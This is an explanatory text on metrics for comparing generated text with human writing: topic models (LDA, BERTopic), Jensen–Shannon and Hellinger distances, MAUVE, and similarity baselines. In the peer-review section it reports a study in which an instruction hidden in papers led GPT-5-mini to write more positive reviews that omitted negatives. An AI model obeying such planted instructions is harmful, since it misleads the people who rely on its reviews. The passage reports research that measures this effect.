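| Jina-v5-Nano | 0.2 billion | 0.870 | $0.01 |
| SFR-2 | 7.1 billion | 0.779 | $0.14 |

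The best embedding models and the best prompted language model score equally well on similarity, but their prices differ greatly. Model size matters little for similarity, since Jina-v5-Nano comes within 0.02 of the top score with a small fraction of the parameters. SFR-2 is the best of all 36 models at sorting texts into categories but is far behind on similarity. An encoder's similarity results are therefore a better guide than its overall rank when choosing one to compare candidates with references.

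## Topic models: comparing what texts are about

A developer can't tell from a low cosine between two sentence vectors how the sentences differ, because the individual numbers in the vectors have no clear meaning. A topic model represents a text with numbers that people can interpret. For example, a news article might be 60% politics, 30% journalism and 10% music, so two texts can be compared by comparing two short lists of proportions. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003).

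### Topics and mixtures

In LDA, a topic is a probability distribution over words. Every word in the vocabulary has some probability in every topic, and the probabilities within a topic add up to 1. A politics topic gives "President" a high probability and "concert" a low one. People choose names such as "politics" themselves, after looking at each topic's most probable words.

A text is a mixture of topics. LDA assumes that every text came from a random process:

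1. Draw the text's topic distribution θ, a list of proportions θ₁ … θ_K that sum to 1. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose settings α₁ … α_K determine whether texts tend to have one dominant topic or an even mixture.
2. For each word of the text, pick a topic at random, choosing topic k with probability θ_k.
3. Pick the word itself at random from that topic, choosing word w with probability β_kw.

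The probability of w at any position is therefore Σ_k θ_k × β_kw.

People don't write this way, but the assumption lets the model infer topics from texts. Training alternates between estimating each text's topic mixture with the topics held fixed and recalculating the topics from the words that these mixtures assign to them. Words that often occur in the same texts end up with high probabilities in the same topic.

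Blei and colleagues trained a model with 100 topics on 16,000 Associated Press articles, then applied it to an article from outside the training set. The article reported that the Hearst Foundation was giving $1.25 million to Lincoln Center, the Metropolitan Opera, the New York Philharmonic and the Juilliard School. The model represented it as a mixture of four topics, which the researchers named Arts, Budgets, Children and Education. But because the model treats each word separately, it split the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" across several topics.

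### Inferring the mixture of a new text

For a new text, the topics stay fixed and only the mixture is unknown. An exact calculation is not feasible, so Blei and colleagues approximate it. Let φ_nk be the share of word n that belongs to topic k, and let γ_k be roughly the number of words that topic k accounts for. The algorithm starts with equal shares and repeats two updates:

φ_nk ∝ β_kw × exp(Ψ(γ_k)), where w is the n-th word

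γ_k = α_k + Σ_n φ_nk

The sign ∝ means that each word's shares are scaled to add up to 1. Ψ is the digamma function, and exp(Ψ(γ)) is close to γ − ½ when γ is above 1. A word therefore goes mainly to topics that favor it and also account for much of the rest of the text. When the numbers stop changing, the estimate of θ_k is γ_k divided by the sum of all the γ's.

Suppose there are only two topics, both with α = 0.1, and the text has three content words with these made-up probabilities:

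| Word | Politics | Music |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.040 | 0.001 |
| press | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| band | 0.001 | 0.030 |

In the first round, politics gets 0.020/(0.020 + 0.005) = 0.80 of "press", 0.98 of "President" and 0.03 of "band". Adding α to each topic's shares gives totals of 1.91 for politics and 1.29 for music. Politics now has the larger total, so its share of "press" rises to 0.87 in the second round. The totals settle at 2.06 and 1.14, which makes the text 64% politics and 36% music.

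The position of a word appears nowhere in these formulas. LDA is therefore as blind to word order as Word Mover's Distance.

### Two distances between mixtures

Take three invented texts with three topics:

| Text | Politics | Journalism | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a press conference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Article about a leaked memo | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Concert review | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

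The standard measures build on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from distribution P to distribution Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ_k p_k × log₂(p_k / q_k)

KL has two drawbacks as a text metric. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and there is no finite result if P contains a topic that is absent from Q. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average M, where m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2:

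JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no topic. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69.

For the press conference and the memo, M is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). The KL divergence from the press conference to M is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.35) + 0 = 0.0086

and from the memo to M it is 0.0083, so JSD is 0.008. For the press conference and the concert review, M is (0.35, 0.20, 0.45), the two divergences are 0.425 and 0.383, and JSD is 0.404.

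Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the proportions:

H = √(½ × Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)²)

It also runs from 0 to 1. Apart from the factor ½, it is the Euclidean distance between two lists of square roots, so fast search methods for Euclidean distance work with it too.

| Pair | JSD | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference and memo | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Press conference and concert | 0.404 | 0.547 |
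| Memo and concert | 0.398 | 0.542 |

The two measures rank the pairs in the same order, but JSD gives much smaller values for small differences. Doubling a small shift in the proportions roughly doubles the Hellinger distance and quadruples JSD. Here, a JSD of only 0.008 means that a tenth of the text has moved from politics to journalism.

### Early tests on sentences and student answers

*Similarity Measures Based on Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Rus, Niraula and Banjade, 2013) tests LDA as a measure of similarity between sentences. It compares LDA with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each document and compresses it so that each word has a vector of, typically, 300 numbers. To compare two texts, LSA adds up the word vectors in each and takes the cosine between the two sums. The paper points out that LSA has only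 one vector for each word, while in LDA a word with several senses can belong to several topics.

Rus and colleagues tested LDA on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, which contains 5,801 pairs of news sentences averaging 17 words each. About two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" is right 66.5% of the time on the test set. They used LDA in two ways. One method compared the topic distributions of the two sentences, using Hellinger distance among other measures. The other represented each word by its weight in every topic, compared words by these weights, and paired words across the two sentences, with each word having at most one partner.

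Niraula, Banjade and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments with semantic similarity measures based on LDA and LSA*, tested both approaches on the same corpus and on student answers from tutoring programs. Describing words by their topics worked better than comparing topic distributions, as one would expect with texts this short. In the three-word example, deleting "band" would raise the share of politics from 64% to 95%, whereas adding or deleting one word in a text of several hundred would hardly change its topic distribution.

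The method is better suited to longer texts and to tasks that depend on relatedness. Celikyilmaz, Hakkani-Tiir and Tur (2010), in *LDA based similarity modeling for question answering*, used LDA to rank passages that might answer a question. Other developers used it to link related documents in large collections. The Stanford Dissertation Browser, for example, compared more than 9,000 thesis abstracts by the cosine of their topic distributions. Towne, Rosé and Herbsleb (2016) complain in *Measuring Similarity Similarly* that developers of such systems rarely checked whether readers also found the linked documents similar. In their own comparison with human judgments, replacing cosine with other measures made little difference.

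### Scoring generated poems

A topic distribution can also score a single text without a reference. In *LDA-Based Scoring of Sequences Generated by RNN for Automatic Tanka Composition*, Masada and Takasu (2018) used one to pick out good poems from many generated tanka, which are Japanese poems in five parts, usually of 5, 7, 5, 7 and 7 syllables. They trained a small neural network and a 50-topic LDA model on 143,550 tanka, then generated 100,000 new poems. As a rough check of grammar, they discarded any new poem with a part that occurred in no training poem.

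They then ranked the rest by topic entropy:

−Σ_k θ_k × log θ_k

Low entropy means one topic dominates. Of the three invented texts above, the concert review has the lowest entropy, at 0.92 with base-2 logarithms, followed by the press conference at 1.30 and the memo at 1.36. For comparison, Masada and Takasu also ranked the poems by the probability the network gave them.

The poems with the highest probability sometimes mixed up the seasons, a serious fault in a tanka. One combined cherry blossom with snow. They also repeated each other more: the 200 best poems by probability contained 678 different parts out of 1,000, while the 200 best by topic entropy contained 806. But the poems with low entropy tended to use the same word twice, probably because repeating a word concentrates the mixture on one topic. The experiment is evidence of greater variety, but nobody rated the poems, so it doesn't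 show whether they were better.

### BERTopic: clusters of embeddings

Recent comparisons mostly use embeddings instead of word counts. BERTopic, a method from 2022, groups texts whose embeddings lie close together. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), who applied it to peer reviews in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, followed these steps:

1. Encode each text as one vector with a sentence encoder.
2. Reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which tries to keep neighbors close together.
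3. Cluster the shorter vectors. Each cluster is a topic.
4. Find the words that are typical of each cluster, using a version of TF-IDF that compares clusters instead of single documents.

(MAUVE, a metric for whole collections, also clusters embeddings.)

LDA defines a topic by its word probabilities, while BERTopic first groups texts into clusters and then picks typical words to describe each one. LDA can connect "media" with "press" only through the texts it was trained on. BERTopic's encoder was trained on far more text, so BERTopic can place two comments in the same cluster even if they share no words.

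LDA represents each text as a mixture of topics, whereas clustering, as Zhu and colleagues use it, assigns each text to exactly one topic. With clustering, a topic distribution therefore describes a collection of texts rather than a single text. If 30 of 100 review comments fall into the cluster about missing experiments, that topic's proportion is 0.30. This suits short comments because each needs only one label, and the proportions come from counting many comments.

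### Peer reviews by people and by models

Zhu and colleagues collected human reviews of 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences and had GPT-5-mini review the same papers. They split the reviews into individual strengths and weaknesses, and a language model condensed each point to a label of one to five words. BERTopic sorted the labels into 80 clusters, which two of the researchers grouped by hand into eight themes. The table shows how large a share of the points fell under some of these themes:

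| Theme | Human reviews | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| *Strengths* | | |
| Novelty of the design | 29% | 17% |
| Rigor of the experiments | 29% | 40% |
| Clarity of presentation | 15% | 5% |
| Technical implementation | 11% | 16% |
| *Weaknesses* | | |
| Clarity of presentation | 24% | 5% |
| Technical implementation | 24% | 31% |
| Theoretical analysis | 16% | 19% |

The JSD between human and model reviews was 0.031 for strengths and 0.043 for weaknesses, which Zhu and colleagues call moderate. These figures match the published percentages only if computed with natural logarithms, so on the base-2 scale used above they would be 0.045 and 0.062. Most of the divergence in weaknesses comes from one theme, clarity. Merging the other seven themes into one lowers the JSD only from 0.043 to 0.039. People criticized the presentation about five times as often as the model did, a difference that is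 not apparent from the small JSD.

Agreement across all the papers also doesn't guarantee agreement on a particular paper. For each paper, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of topics that both the model and the human reviewers raised by the number that either raised. For about two-thirds of the papers, the result was between 0.3 and 0.6.

They also hid an instruction in the papers for the model to give a positive review and not highlight any negatives. The average rating rose by 0.35 points, but the topics hardly changed (JSD was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses), so a topic comparison can miss a change in the verdict.

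Other models besides GPT-5-mini also show the gap in weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares 12 models with human reviewers and finds that most diverge more on weaknesses than on strengths. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among those further away.

The differences a study finds depend partly on how it forms its topics. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared human reviews of 300 papers from a 2026 conference with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They embedded each stated weakness and clustered the vectors into 14 groups. Complaints about missing comparisons with existing methods were more common in the models' reviews, while complaints about the cost of computation were more common in the human reviews.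 Zhu and colleagues, who used eight themes, placed training costs under technical implementation, which drew more criticism from the model than from people. The results don't necessarily conflict, since that theme also covers much else.

Several of the 14 clusters reflect the subject of the paper as well as the kind of complaint. For example, separate clusters cover limited novelty in general and limited novelty in work on diffusion models, which generate images and other data. Condensing the comments to short labels first, as Zhu and colleagues did, probably reduces this problem.

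### Identity groups and synthetic consumers

Topic comparisons can also reveal differences between two sets of generated texts. In *Unequal Voices* (2025, revised 2026), Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar asked whether language models restrict queer characters to a narrower range of subjects. They gave four open-weight models the same everyday situations and changed only the description of the person, for example "gay man", "straight man" or just "man". The situations came from five contexts: housing, medicine, work, letters of recommendation and everyday conversation. For each model and context, they generated 18,600 texts, removed the identity terms and sorted the texts with BERTopic. Their measure, topic divergence, is the JSD between the topic distributions of two groups.

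Two samples from the same source will almost never have exactly the same topic proportions, so a JSD above 0 isn't enough to show that their sources differ. Ghosal and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled groups diverge as much as the real ones. In every model and context, the texts about queer people differed from both other groups by more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). For instance, conversations with queer patients were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a broader range of complaints. Letters of recommendation shared many topics across all groups.

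With so many texts, even a slight difference would be statistically significant, so the test doesn't show whether readers would notice it. Ghosal and colleagues checked this with human raters, who read 204 everyday conversations from each of two models and guessed whether the person was queer. They used a statistical model that treats guesses on unclear texts as coin flips. They estimated that 38% of Gemma 3's texts about queer people and 74% of Llama 3.3's still revealed the identity, and raters recognized nearly all of these.

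France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, compared human answers with generated ones in a marketing study. They asked 173 American students for up to four words or phrases about each of five cities and prompted language models to give the same number of responses. For the topic comparison, they chose the Gemini 2.5 settings that produced a vocabulary about as diverse as the students'. They used structural topic models, which are related to LDA but let the topic mixture depend on known facts about a text, in this case the city.

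Both sets of answers produced nine topics and shared broad themes such as nightlife, crowds and high prices, but their emphasis differed. The students' answers had topics about casinos, which the generated answers mentioned too rarely to form one. The generated answers had topics about Nashville's hot chicken and bachelorette parties. Much of the generated answers' apparent diversity came from invented adjectives such as "gumboscented" and "walletemptying", which added no new subjects.

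France and Albinsson fitted a separate model to each set, so they compared the topics by reading the word lists. Calculating a JSD requires a single set of topics for both collections, because otherwise topic 3 in one does not correspond to topic 3 in the other. Ghosal and colleagues warn against comparing their divergences across models or contexts, because each has its own topics.

### The number of topics and the training text

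The score depends on how many topics the analyst chooses. If politics and journalism in the invented example are merged into a single topic, "public affairs", the press conference and the memo both become 90% public affairs and 10% music, and their JSD falls from 0.008 to exactly 0. Merging topics can never increase the divergence, so the 80 original clusters of Zhu and colleagues would have given a JSD at least as high as their eight themes did.

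There is no single correct number of topics. Rus and colleagues note that too few topics group together words with different senses, while too many make the topic distribution of a short text sparse. Two paraphrases may then fall under different topics. A common way to choose the number is to plot how tightly the clusters fit the data and look for the point where adding more clusters barely improves the fit. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found no such point and had to rely on other measures.

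The topics also reflect the training text, including chance associations between words. The 15 most probable words of the Education topic that Blei and colleagues found include "school" and "teachers", but also "Haiti", "Manigat" and "Namphy". The last two are surnames of Haitian presidents. A candidate about Haitian politics would therefore seem to be partly about education. Maheshwari, Jha and colleagues (2017) warn in *SimDoc* that a model trained on computer science papers cannot describe travel blogs accurately, though it may do better on a neighboring field such as statistics.

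### Same topics, different claims

Maheshwari and colleagues illustrate a more basic limit with two sentences. The first is "John loves dogs, but is scared of the cat", and the second rearranges the same nine words to say that the cat loves John but is scared of dogs. LDA infers the same topic mixture for both, so their JSD is exactly 0, regardless of the number or quality of the topics. The same would be true of two long articles that used the same words to reach opposite conclusions. Negation can also be lost, because many stop-word lists include "not" and preprocessing then deletes it.

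SimDoc, their own method, takes the order of topics into account. It replaces each word with its most probable topic and aligns the two sequences with an algorithm that biologists use to compare genes and proteins. If John belongs to a topic about people, and dogs and cats to one about animals, the first sentence becomes *person, love, animal, fear, animal* and the second *animal, love, person, fear, animal*. The sequences differ, so the similarity is lower. But "John loves the cat, but is scared of dogs" has the same sequence as the first sentence, even though it reverses John's feelings about both animals.

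### When to compare topics

A topic comparison is a poor way to grade one candidate against one reference. At most, it can flag a long candidate that has drifted off the subject. It is well suited to questions about emphasis across many texts, such as whether a summarizer underrepresents the financial parts of company reports, or whether a model's stories cover as many subjects as human ones. The generated texts don't need matching references for this, and each topic's contribution to the JSD shows where the two collections differ.

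Such a comparison needs a baseline, because the size of a JSD depends on the topics and on the number of texts. One baseline is the JSD between two random halves of the human texts, calculated with the same topics. If it is as large as the JSD between the human and generated texts, the comparison has found no difference in subject matter.

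## Comparing collections of texts

One reference per prompt is of limited use in open-ended generation, where many different outputs can be good. A metric can instead compare a collection of model outputs with a large collection of human writing, without pairing individual texts. Comparing topic distributions shows how similar the two collections are in subject matter. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares the collections using embeddings and has become the best-known metric of this kind.

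### Scoring a text and scoring a collection

A simpler approach would be to score each output separately and take the average. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what every such average misses. Let s(x) be the score of text x and G(x) the probability that the model writes it. The expected score is

Σ_x G(x) × s(x)

An average score can't exceed the highest individual score, so a model gets the best possible average by writing its highest-scoring text every time. This is true of any metric that scores texts individually, including human ratings of one text at a time.

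To demonstrate the problem, Franca and Tong wrote a program that lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages over and over, with the same output on every run. Its perplexity under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of human web text and better than that of 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison. The program's MAUVE score was 0.004, while the trained models scored between 0.31 and 0.93.

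Trained models can have a milder form of the same fault. For example, CoBit-M's outputs were unusually similar to each other. A large language model that compared texts in pairs ranked CoBit-M third of the 12, but MAUVE ranked it last.

### From texts to a curve

MAUVE first turns each collection into a histogram:

1. Collect human and generated texts. Pillutla and colleagues gave a model the first 35 tokens of a human-written web page and let it continue to at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. They did this 5,000 times.
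2. Run each text through GPT-2 and keep the vector that the network produces at the last token.
3. Pool the vectors from both sources and sort them into k clusters with k-means, which places every vector in the cluster with the nearest center. The default k is 500.
4. Count. The share of human texts in each cluster gives the histogram P, and the share of generated texts gives Q.

P and Q can differ because of two kinds of error. A Type I error is text that the model writes but a person would not, such as the same sentence repeated for a page. A Type II error is human text that the model never writes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P) measures Type I errors and KL(P, Q) measures Type II errors.

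To avoid infinite values, MAUVE compares both histograms with a mixture of the two, as Jensen–Shannon divergence does:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from the model's histogram to the human one. Each λ gives a point on a curve:

x = exp(−c × KL(Q, R_λ))

y = exp(−c × KL(P, R_λ))

KL uses natural logarithms here, and c is a constant, normally 5. A large Type I error makes x small, and a large Type II error makes y small. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve after adding the end points (0, 1) and (1, 0). It is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap. Jensen–Shannon divergence uses only the point at λ = ½.

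### An example with three clusters

Suppose there are three clusters, which happen to contain news reports, recipes and personal stories. The human texts are split 40%, 40% and 20% among them, so their histogram is P = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The model's texts are half news reports and half recipes, with no personal stories, so their histogram is Q = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

At λ = ½ the mixture is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the two divergences are

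KL(Q, R) = 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105

KL(P, R) = 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Multiplying by −5 and exponentiating gives the point (0.59, 0.80). Other values of λ give the rest of the curve:

| λ | Mixture | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.500, 0.000) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | (0.475, 0.475, 0.050) | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | (0.425, 0.425, 0.150) | 0.44 | 0.96 |
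| 1 | (0.400, 0.400, 0.200) | 0.33 | 1.00 |

At λ = 0 the mixture contains no stories, so the Type II error is infinite and y is 0. At λ = 1 the mixture is the human histogram, and x is 0.33 rather than 0 because people also write everything the model writes. The area under the sloping part of the curve is 0.42. The flat stretch from (0.33, 1) to (0, 1) adds 0.33, so the MAUVE score is 0.75.

Swapping the histograms describes a model that puts a fifth of its output, all gibberish, in a cluster with no human texts. The curve is the mirror image of the first one, and the area is again 0.75. Because the score combines both errors, a developer has to look at the curve to see which one the model makes.

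The score also depends on c. With c = 1 instead of 5, the same histograms score 0.98. A model that keeps repeating one excellent news report has the histogram (1, 0, 0) and scores 0.17 with c = 5.

### Results with GPT-2

The original experiments used models from 2019. The human scores in the table come from paired comparisons, and a higher score means that raters preferred the text more often:

| Source of the text | MAUVE | Human score |
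|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding | 0.02 | not rated |
| GPT-2 XL, ancestral sampling | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 0.94 | 15.7 |
| GPT-2 large, nucleus sampling | 0.936 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 medium, nucleus sampling | 0.915 | −3.4 |
| GPT-2 small, nucleus sampling | 0.878 | −15.9 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, which made GPT-2 repeat itself. Ancestral sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Nucleus sampling does the same but excludes the least likely words. MAUVE put the three methods in the expected order and also ranked the models by size. By contrast, a measure of the gap in perplexity between generated and human text rated greedy decoding above ancestral sampling.

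The score also fell steadily as Pillutla and colleagues let the models write longer texts. This matches earlier observations that GPT-2 tended to wander off the subject.

In the human evaluation, 214 crowd workers compared texts written by people and texts generated by GPT-2 under eight settings. The Spearman correlation between MAUVE and their preferences was 0.95 for how human-like the text was, 0.81 for how interesting it was and 0.86 for how much sense it made. For the perplexity measure, the correlations were 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74. Each correlation is based on only eight points, all from one family of models. The raters also saw at most 256 tokens of each text, while MAUVE used up to 1,024.

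Two groups reused the same human ratings in 2026 and got very different results. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, generated new texts of 1,024 tokens with the same eight settings and reported worst-case correlations of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.76. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, scored the 256-token texts that the raters had seen, and the correlations were −0.21, 0.00 and −0.19. They had only about 600 texts per setting, and MAUVE gave all eight settings nearly the same score. When they replaced GPT-2's vectors with vectors from another network, ELECTRA, the correlations rose to 0.90, 0.79 and 0.93. The original result therefore seems to hold for large numbers of long texts, but with short texts it depends on the choice of network.

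### Why MAUVE works

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found that MAUVE's success depends on its clusters and hardly at all on the divergence curve, which Pillutla and colleagues had credited. In theory, MAUVE compares the probabilities that people and the model give to every possible text. Nobody can calculate these, so it compares cluster histograms instead, but they are a poor substitute. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated the probability of GPT-2's texts from their clusters, the estimates correlated negatively with the true probabilities. A simple model that counts word sequences estimated them much better.

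They then calculated five divergences, including the area under MAUVE's curve, once from word-sequence models and once from clusters. All five agreed better with the human ratings when calculated from clusters, even though the word-sequence models were closer to the true probabilities. With clusters, Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly better than the area under MAUVE's curve. A later paper by MAUVE's developers, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), similarly found that every divergence of this general type ranked the systems identically, while methods without learned embeddings missed the expected trends.

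To find out what the clusters respond to, Pimentel and colleagues split 5,000 human web texts into two halves and altered one of them:

- Removing every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed the divergence. By this measure, the damaged text was still closer to human writing than the output of GPT-2 XL was.
- Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect than removing those words.
- Exchanging the first halves of texts at random, so that each one changes subject in the middle, clearly raised the divergence.
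- Removing all stop words, or shuffling all the words in each text, made the collection look completely different from the original.

The clusters therefore reflect coherence and general sentence structure, but they can miss errors that are obvious to a reader. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that this works for evaluating strong models, which rarely make basic grammatical mistakes, though it also lets people game the metric.

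Even the result for shuffled words depends on the details. Liu and colleagues shuffled words only locally, within sentences, and MAUVE hardly responded.

### Recent uses and the effect of settings

MAUVE is now common in research on diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and revise the whole passage in repeated steps. Researchers usually can't calculate the exact probability such a model gives to a text, so they can't report its perplexity on human writing and need a metric that works from samples. *ELF* (2026) reports a best MAUVE score of 0.831 for its model. Researchers also use MAUVE to evaluate synthetic data that protects privacy. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2025) generated artificial clinical notes and scientific abstracts and used MAUVE to check how closely they resembled the real ones.

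Scores from different papers are not comparable. The diffusion model MDLM scores about 0.01 in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), 0.83 in Franca and Tong's tests, and 0.87 in Liu and colleagues' tests. The experiments used different setups, and several choices affect the result.

The number of texts affects the score. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that two samples from the same source may score below 1. Liu and colleagues got a score of about 0.95 when they compared human text with other human text. Using more clusters captures finer differences but leaves fewer texts in each, which makes the histograms noisier. Kornhardt and colleagues used the usual ratio of one cluster for every ten texts and found that a single model's score had still not settled at 5,000 texts.

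The length at which the evaluator cuts the texts also affects the score. Liu and colleagues compared six models at several lengths. The large version of *ELF*'s model dropped from 0.73 at 384 tokens to 0.06 at 512, while GPT-2 large rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

The choice of embedding network matters most. Franca and Tong found that MAUVE and three other distances ranked models almost identically when using the same vectors, but changing the network moved one model from second place to ninth. Hu and colleagues warn that weak embedding networks inflate scores and hide real differences in quality.

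GPT-2's last-token vector is influenced more by the end of a text than by the beginning. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens near the start of each text with random ones, MAUVE didn't detect the damage. In a similar test with a newer network, Liu and colleagues found that an off-topic sentence had about 16 times as much effect at the end of a text as at the beginning. Kornhardt and colleagues propose an alternative, SOL, which uses the vectors of all the tokens. With GPT-2, SOL agreed with the human ratings only slightly better than MAUVE did, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for human-likeness.

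These weaknesses can reverse a ranking. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, MAUVE placed MDLM (0.87) closer to human writing than GPT-2 large (0.77). Two people compared ten texts from each model with human texts, without knowing which was which. In this small sample, they preferred the human text to MDLM's in all 20 judgments, but to GPT-2's in only 9 of 20. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) uses MAUVE only as a secondary check, on the grounds that the score can improve while a model's output distribution is still substantially wrong.

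### Whether MAUVE measures meaning

Although MAUVE uses embeddings, its clusters don't necessarily group texts by content. Pimentel and colleagues tested this by predicting a text's label from the most common label in its cluster. Clusters learned from general web text revealed whether a review was positive or negative, but were little help in identifying its topic or author. Topic and author became predictable only when the clusters were learned from texts that differed mainly in topic or author.

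Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether MAUVE distinguishes a change of meaning from a change of wording. They had a language model rewrite up to three sentences in each of 500 human-written passages. In one version, the new sentences contradicted something else in the passage. In the other, they were harmless paraphrases. The researchers used a close relative of the MAUVE score to measure how far each version moved from human text, in units of the normal variation between human samples. With GPT-2's vectors, the contradictions moved the collection by 27.6 units and the paraphrases by 27.3. With ELECTRA's vectors, the figures were 2.6 and 2.5.

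Different vectors can fix this. Liu and colleagues' own metric, CHORD, gives each passage to a language model with 27 billion parameters, along with a prompt about the coherence and order of its ideas, and uses the resulting vector. With these vectors, contradictions moved the collection by 84.3 units and paraphrases by 6.0. The prompted vectors also worked with MAUVE's clustering, which used them to separate all nine kinds of damage in the test from paraphrasing. CHORD's distance separated only three when used with GPT-2's vectors.

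So a collection metric can detect some failures of meaning if its vectors represent them. Here it detects only that the passages contradict themselves more often than human ones do. Coherent model-written news reports in which every fact was wrong could fall into the same clusters as accurate reports. In its standard form, MAUVE is better described as a measure of how typical a collection is of human writing than of what the texts mean.

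### Single outputs and their prompts

MAUVE can't grade a single output. One text falls into one cluster, so its score depends only on how many human texts share that cluster. A brilliant news report and a dull one would both get 0.17 in the three-cluster example. For the same reason, a low score for a collection doesn't show which texts are bad.

The histograms also don't record which output belongs to which prompt. Suppose a chatbot writes a good answer to each of 5,000 questions, but a fault sends every user someone else's answer. If the metric embeds only the answers, the score stays the same because the collection of answers hasn't changed. Pillutla and colleagues embedded each prompt together with its continuation, so a mismatch could make the combined text incoherent and lower the score, as exchanging the halves of texts did.

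## Turning similarities into scores

To turn a similarity of 0.86 into a score, an evaluator must choose which value counts as no similarity, how widely to spread the values above it, how many references to use, and how to average over many outputs. Depending on these choices, the same system can look excellent or barely better than chance.

### Unrelated pairs as a zero point

Unrelated sentences usually score well above zero on cosine similarity, even though zero would be the natural score for them. Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020), in *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, measured the scores that thirteen metrics give to unrelated sentences. They wanted a way to check whether programs that reword a sentence, for example to make it more polite, preserve its meaning.

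They collected seven sets of 1,000 reworded pairs. For each set they also made 1,000 unrelated pairs by matching sentences from the same source at random, which brought the total to 14,000. More than 300 native English speakers rated how similar the two meanings were on a scale from 1 to 5, with at least three people per pair. In the table, each cell gives the average for the reworded pairs and then for the unrelated ones:

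| Source | People | BERTScore | WMD | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible translations | 3.54 / 2.32 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 1.23 | 0.04 / 0.10 |
| Paralex questions | 3.28 / 1.95 | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.62 / 1.30 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase Database | 3.60 / 1.97 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.29 / 0.58 |
| Formal rewordings | 3.63 / 2.12 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 1.26 | 0.06 / 0.15 |
| Informal rewordings | 3.41 / 2.13 | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 1.24 | 0.09 / 0.15 |
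| Formal to informal, or the reverse | 3.83 / 2.07 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.54 / 1.25 | 0.06 / 0.15 |
| Yelp reviews with the opposite verdict | 2.68 / 2.14 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.08 / 0.19 |

BERTScore's zero point is therefore between 0.82 and 0.85, and real rewordings score only 0.89 to 0.93. The standard deviation is 0.04 for the informal rewordings and 0.02 for the unrelated Paralex questions, so a single pair with a score of 0.87 could easily belong to either group. People also rated unrelated pairs above the bottom of their scale, at about 2 out of 5.

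Yamshchikov and colleagues propose that any metric should, at minimum, rate every unrelated set as less similar than every reworded set. Eleven of the thirteen metrics pass. The two that fail concatenate the minimum, maximum and average of a sentence's word vectors into one sentence vector, then take the cosine between sentence vectors. The last column shows the word2vec version. The original table labels it a similarity, but smaller values indicate closer texts. By this measure, unrelated Bible verses are 0.10 apart, closer than the reworded questions (0.13) or the pairs from the Paraphrase Database (0.29).

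But within each row, the cosine distance is always smaller for the reworded pairs. The metric fails only when the same zero point is used for all seven sources. Bible verses are probably close together because they are long and similar in style, while many entries in the Paraphrase Database are short phrases. A separate baseline for each source would have prevented the failure.

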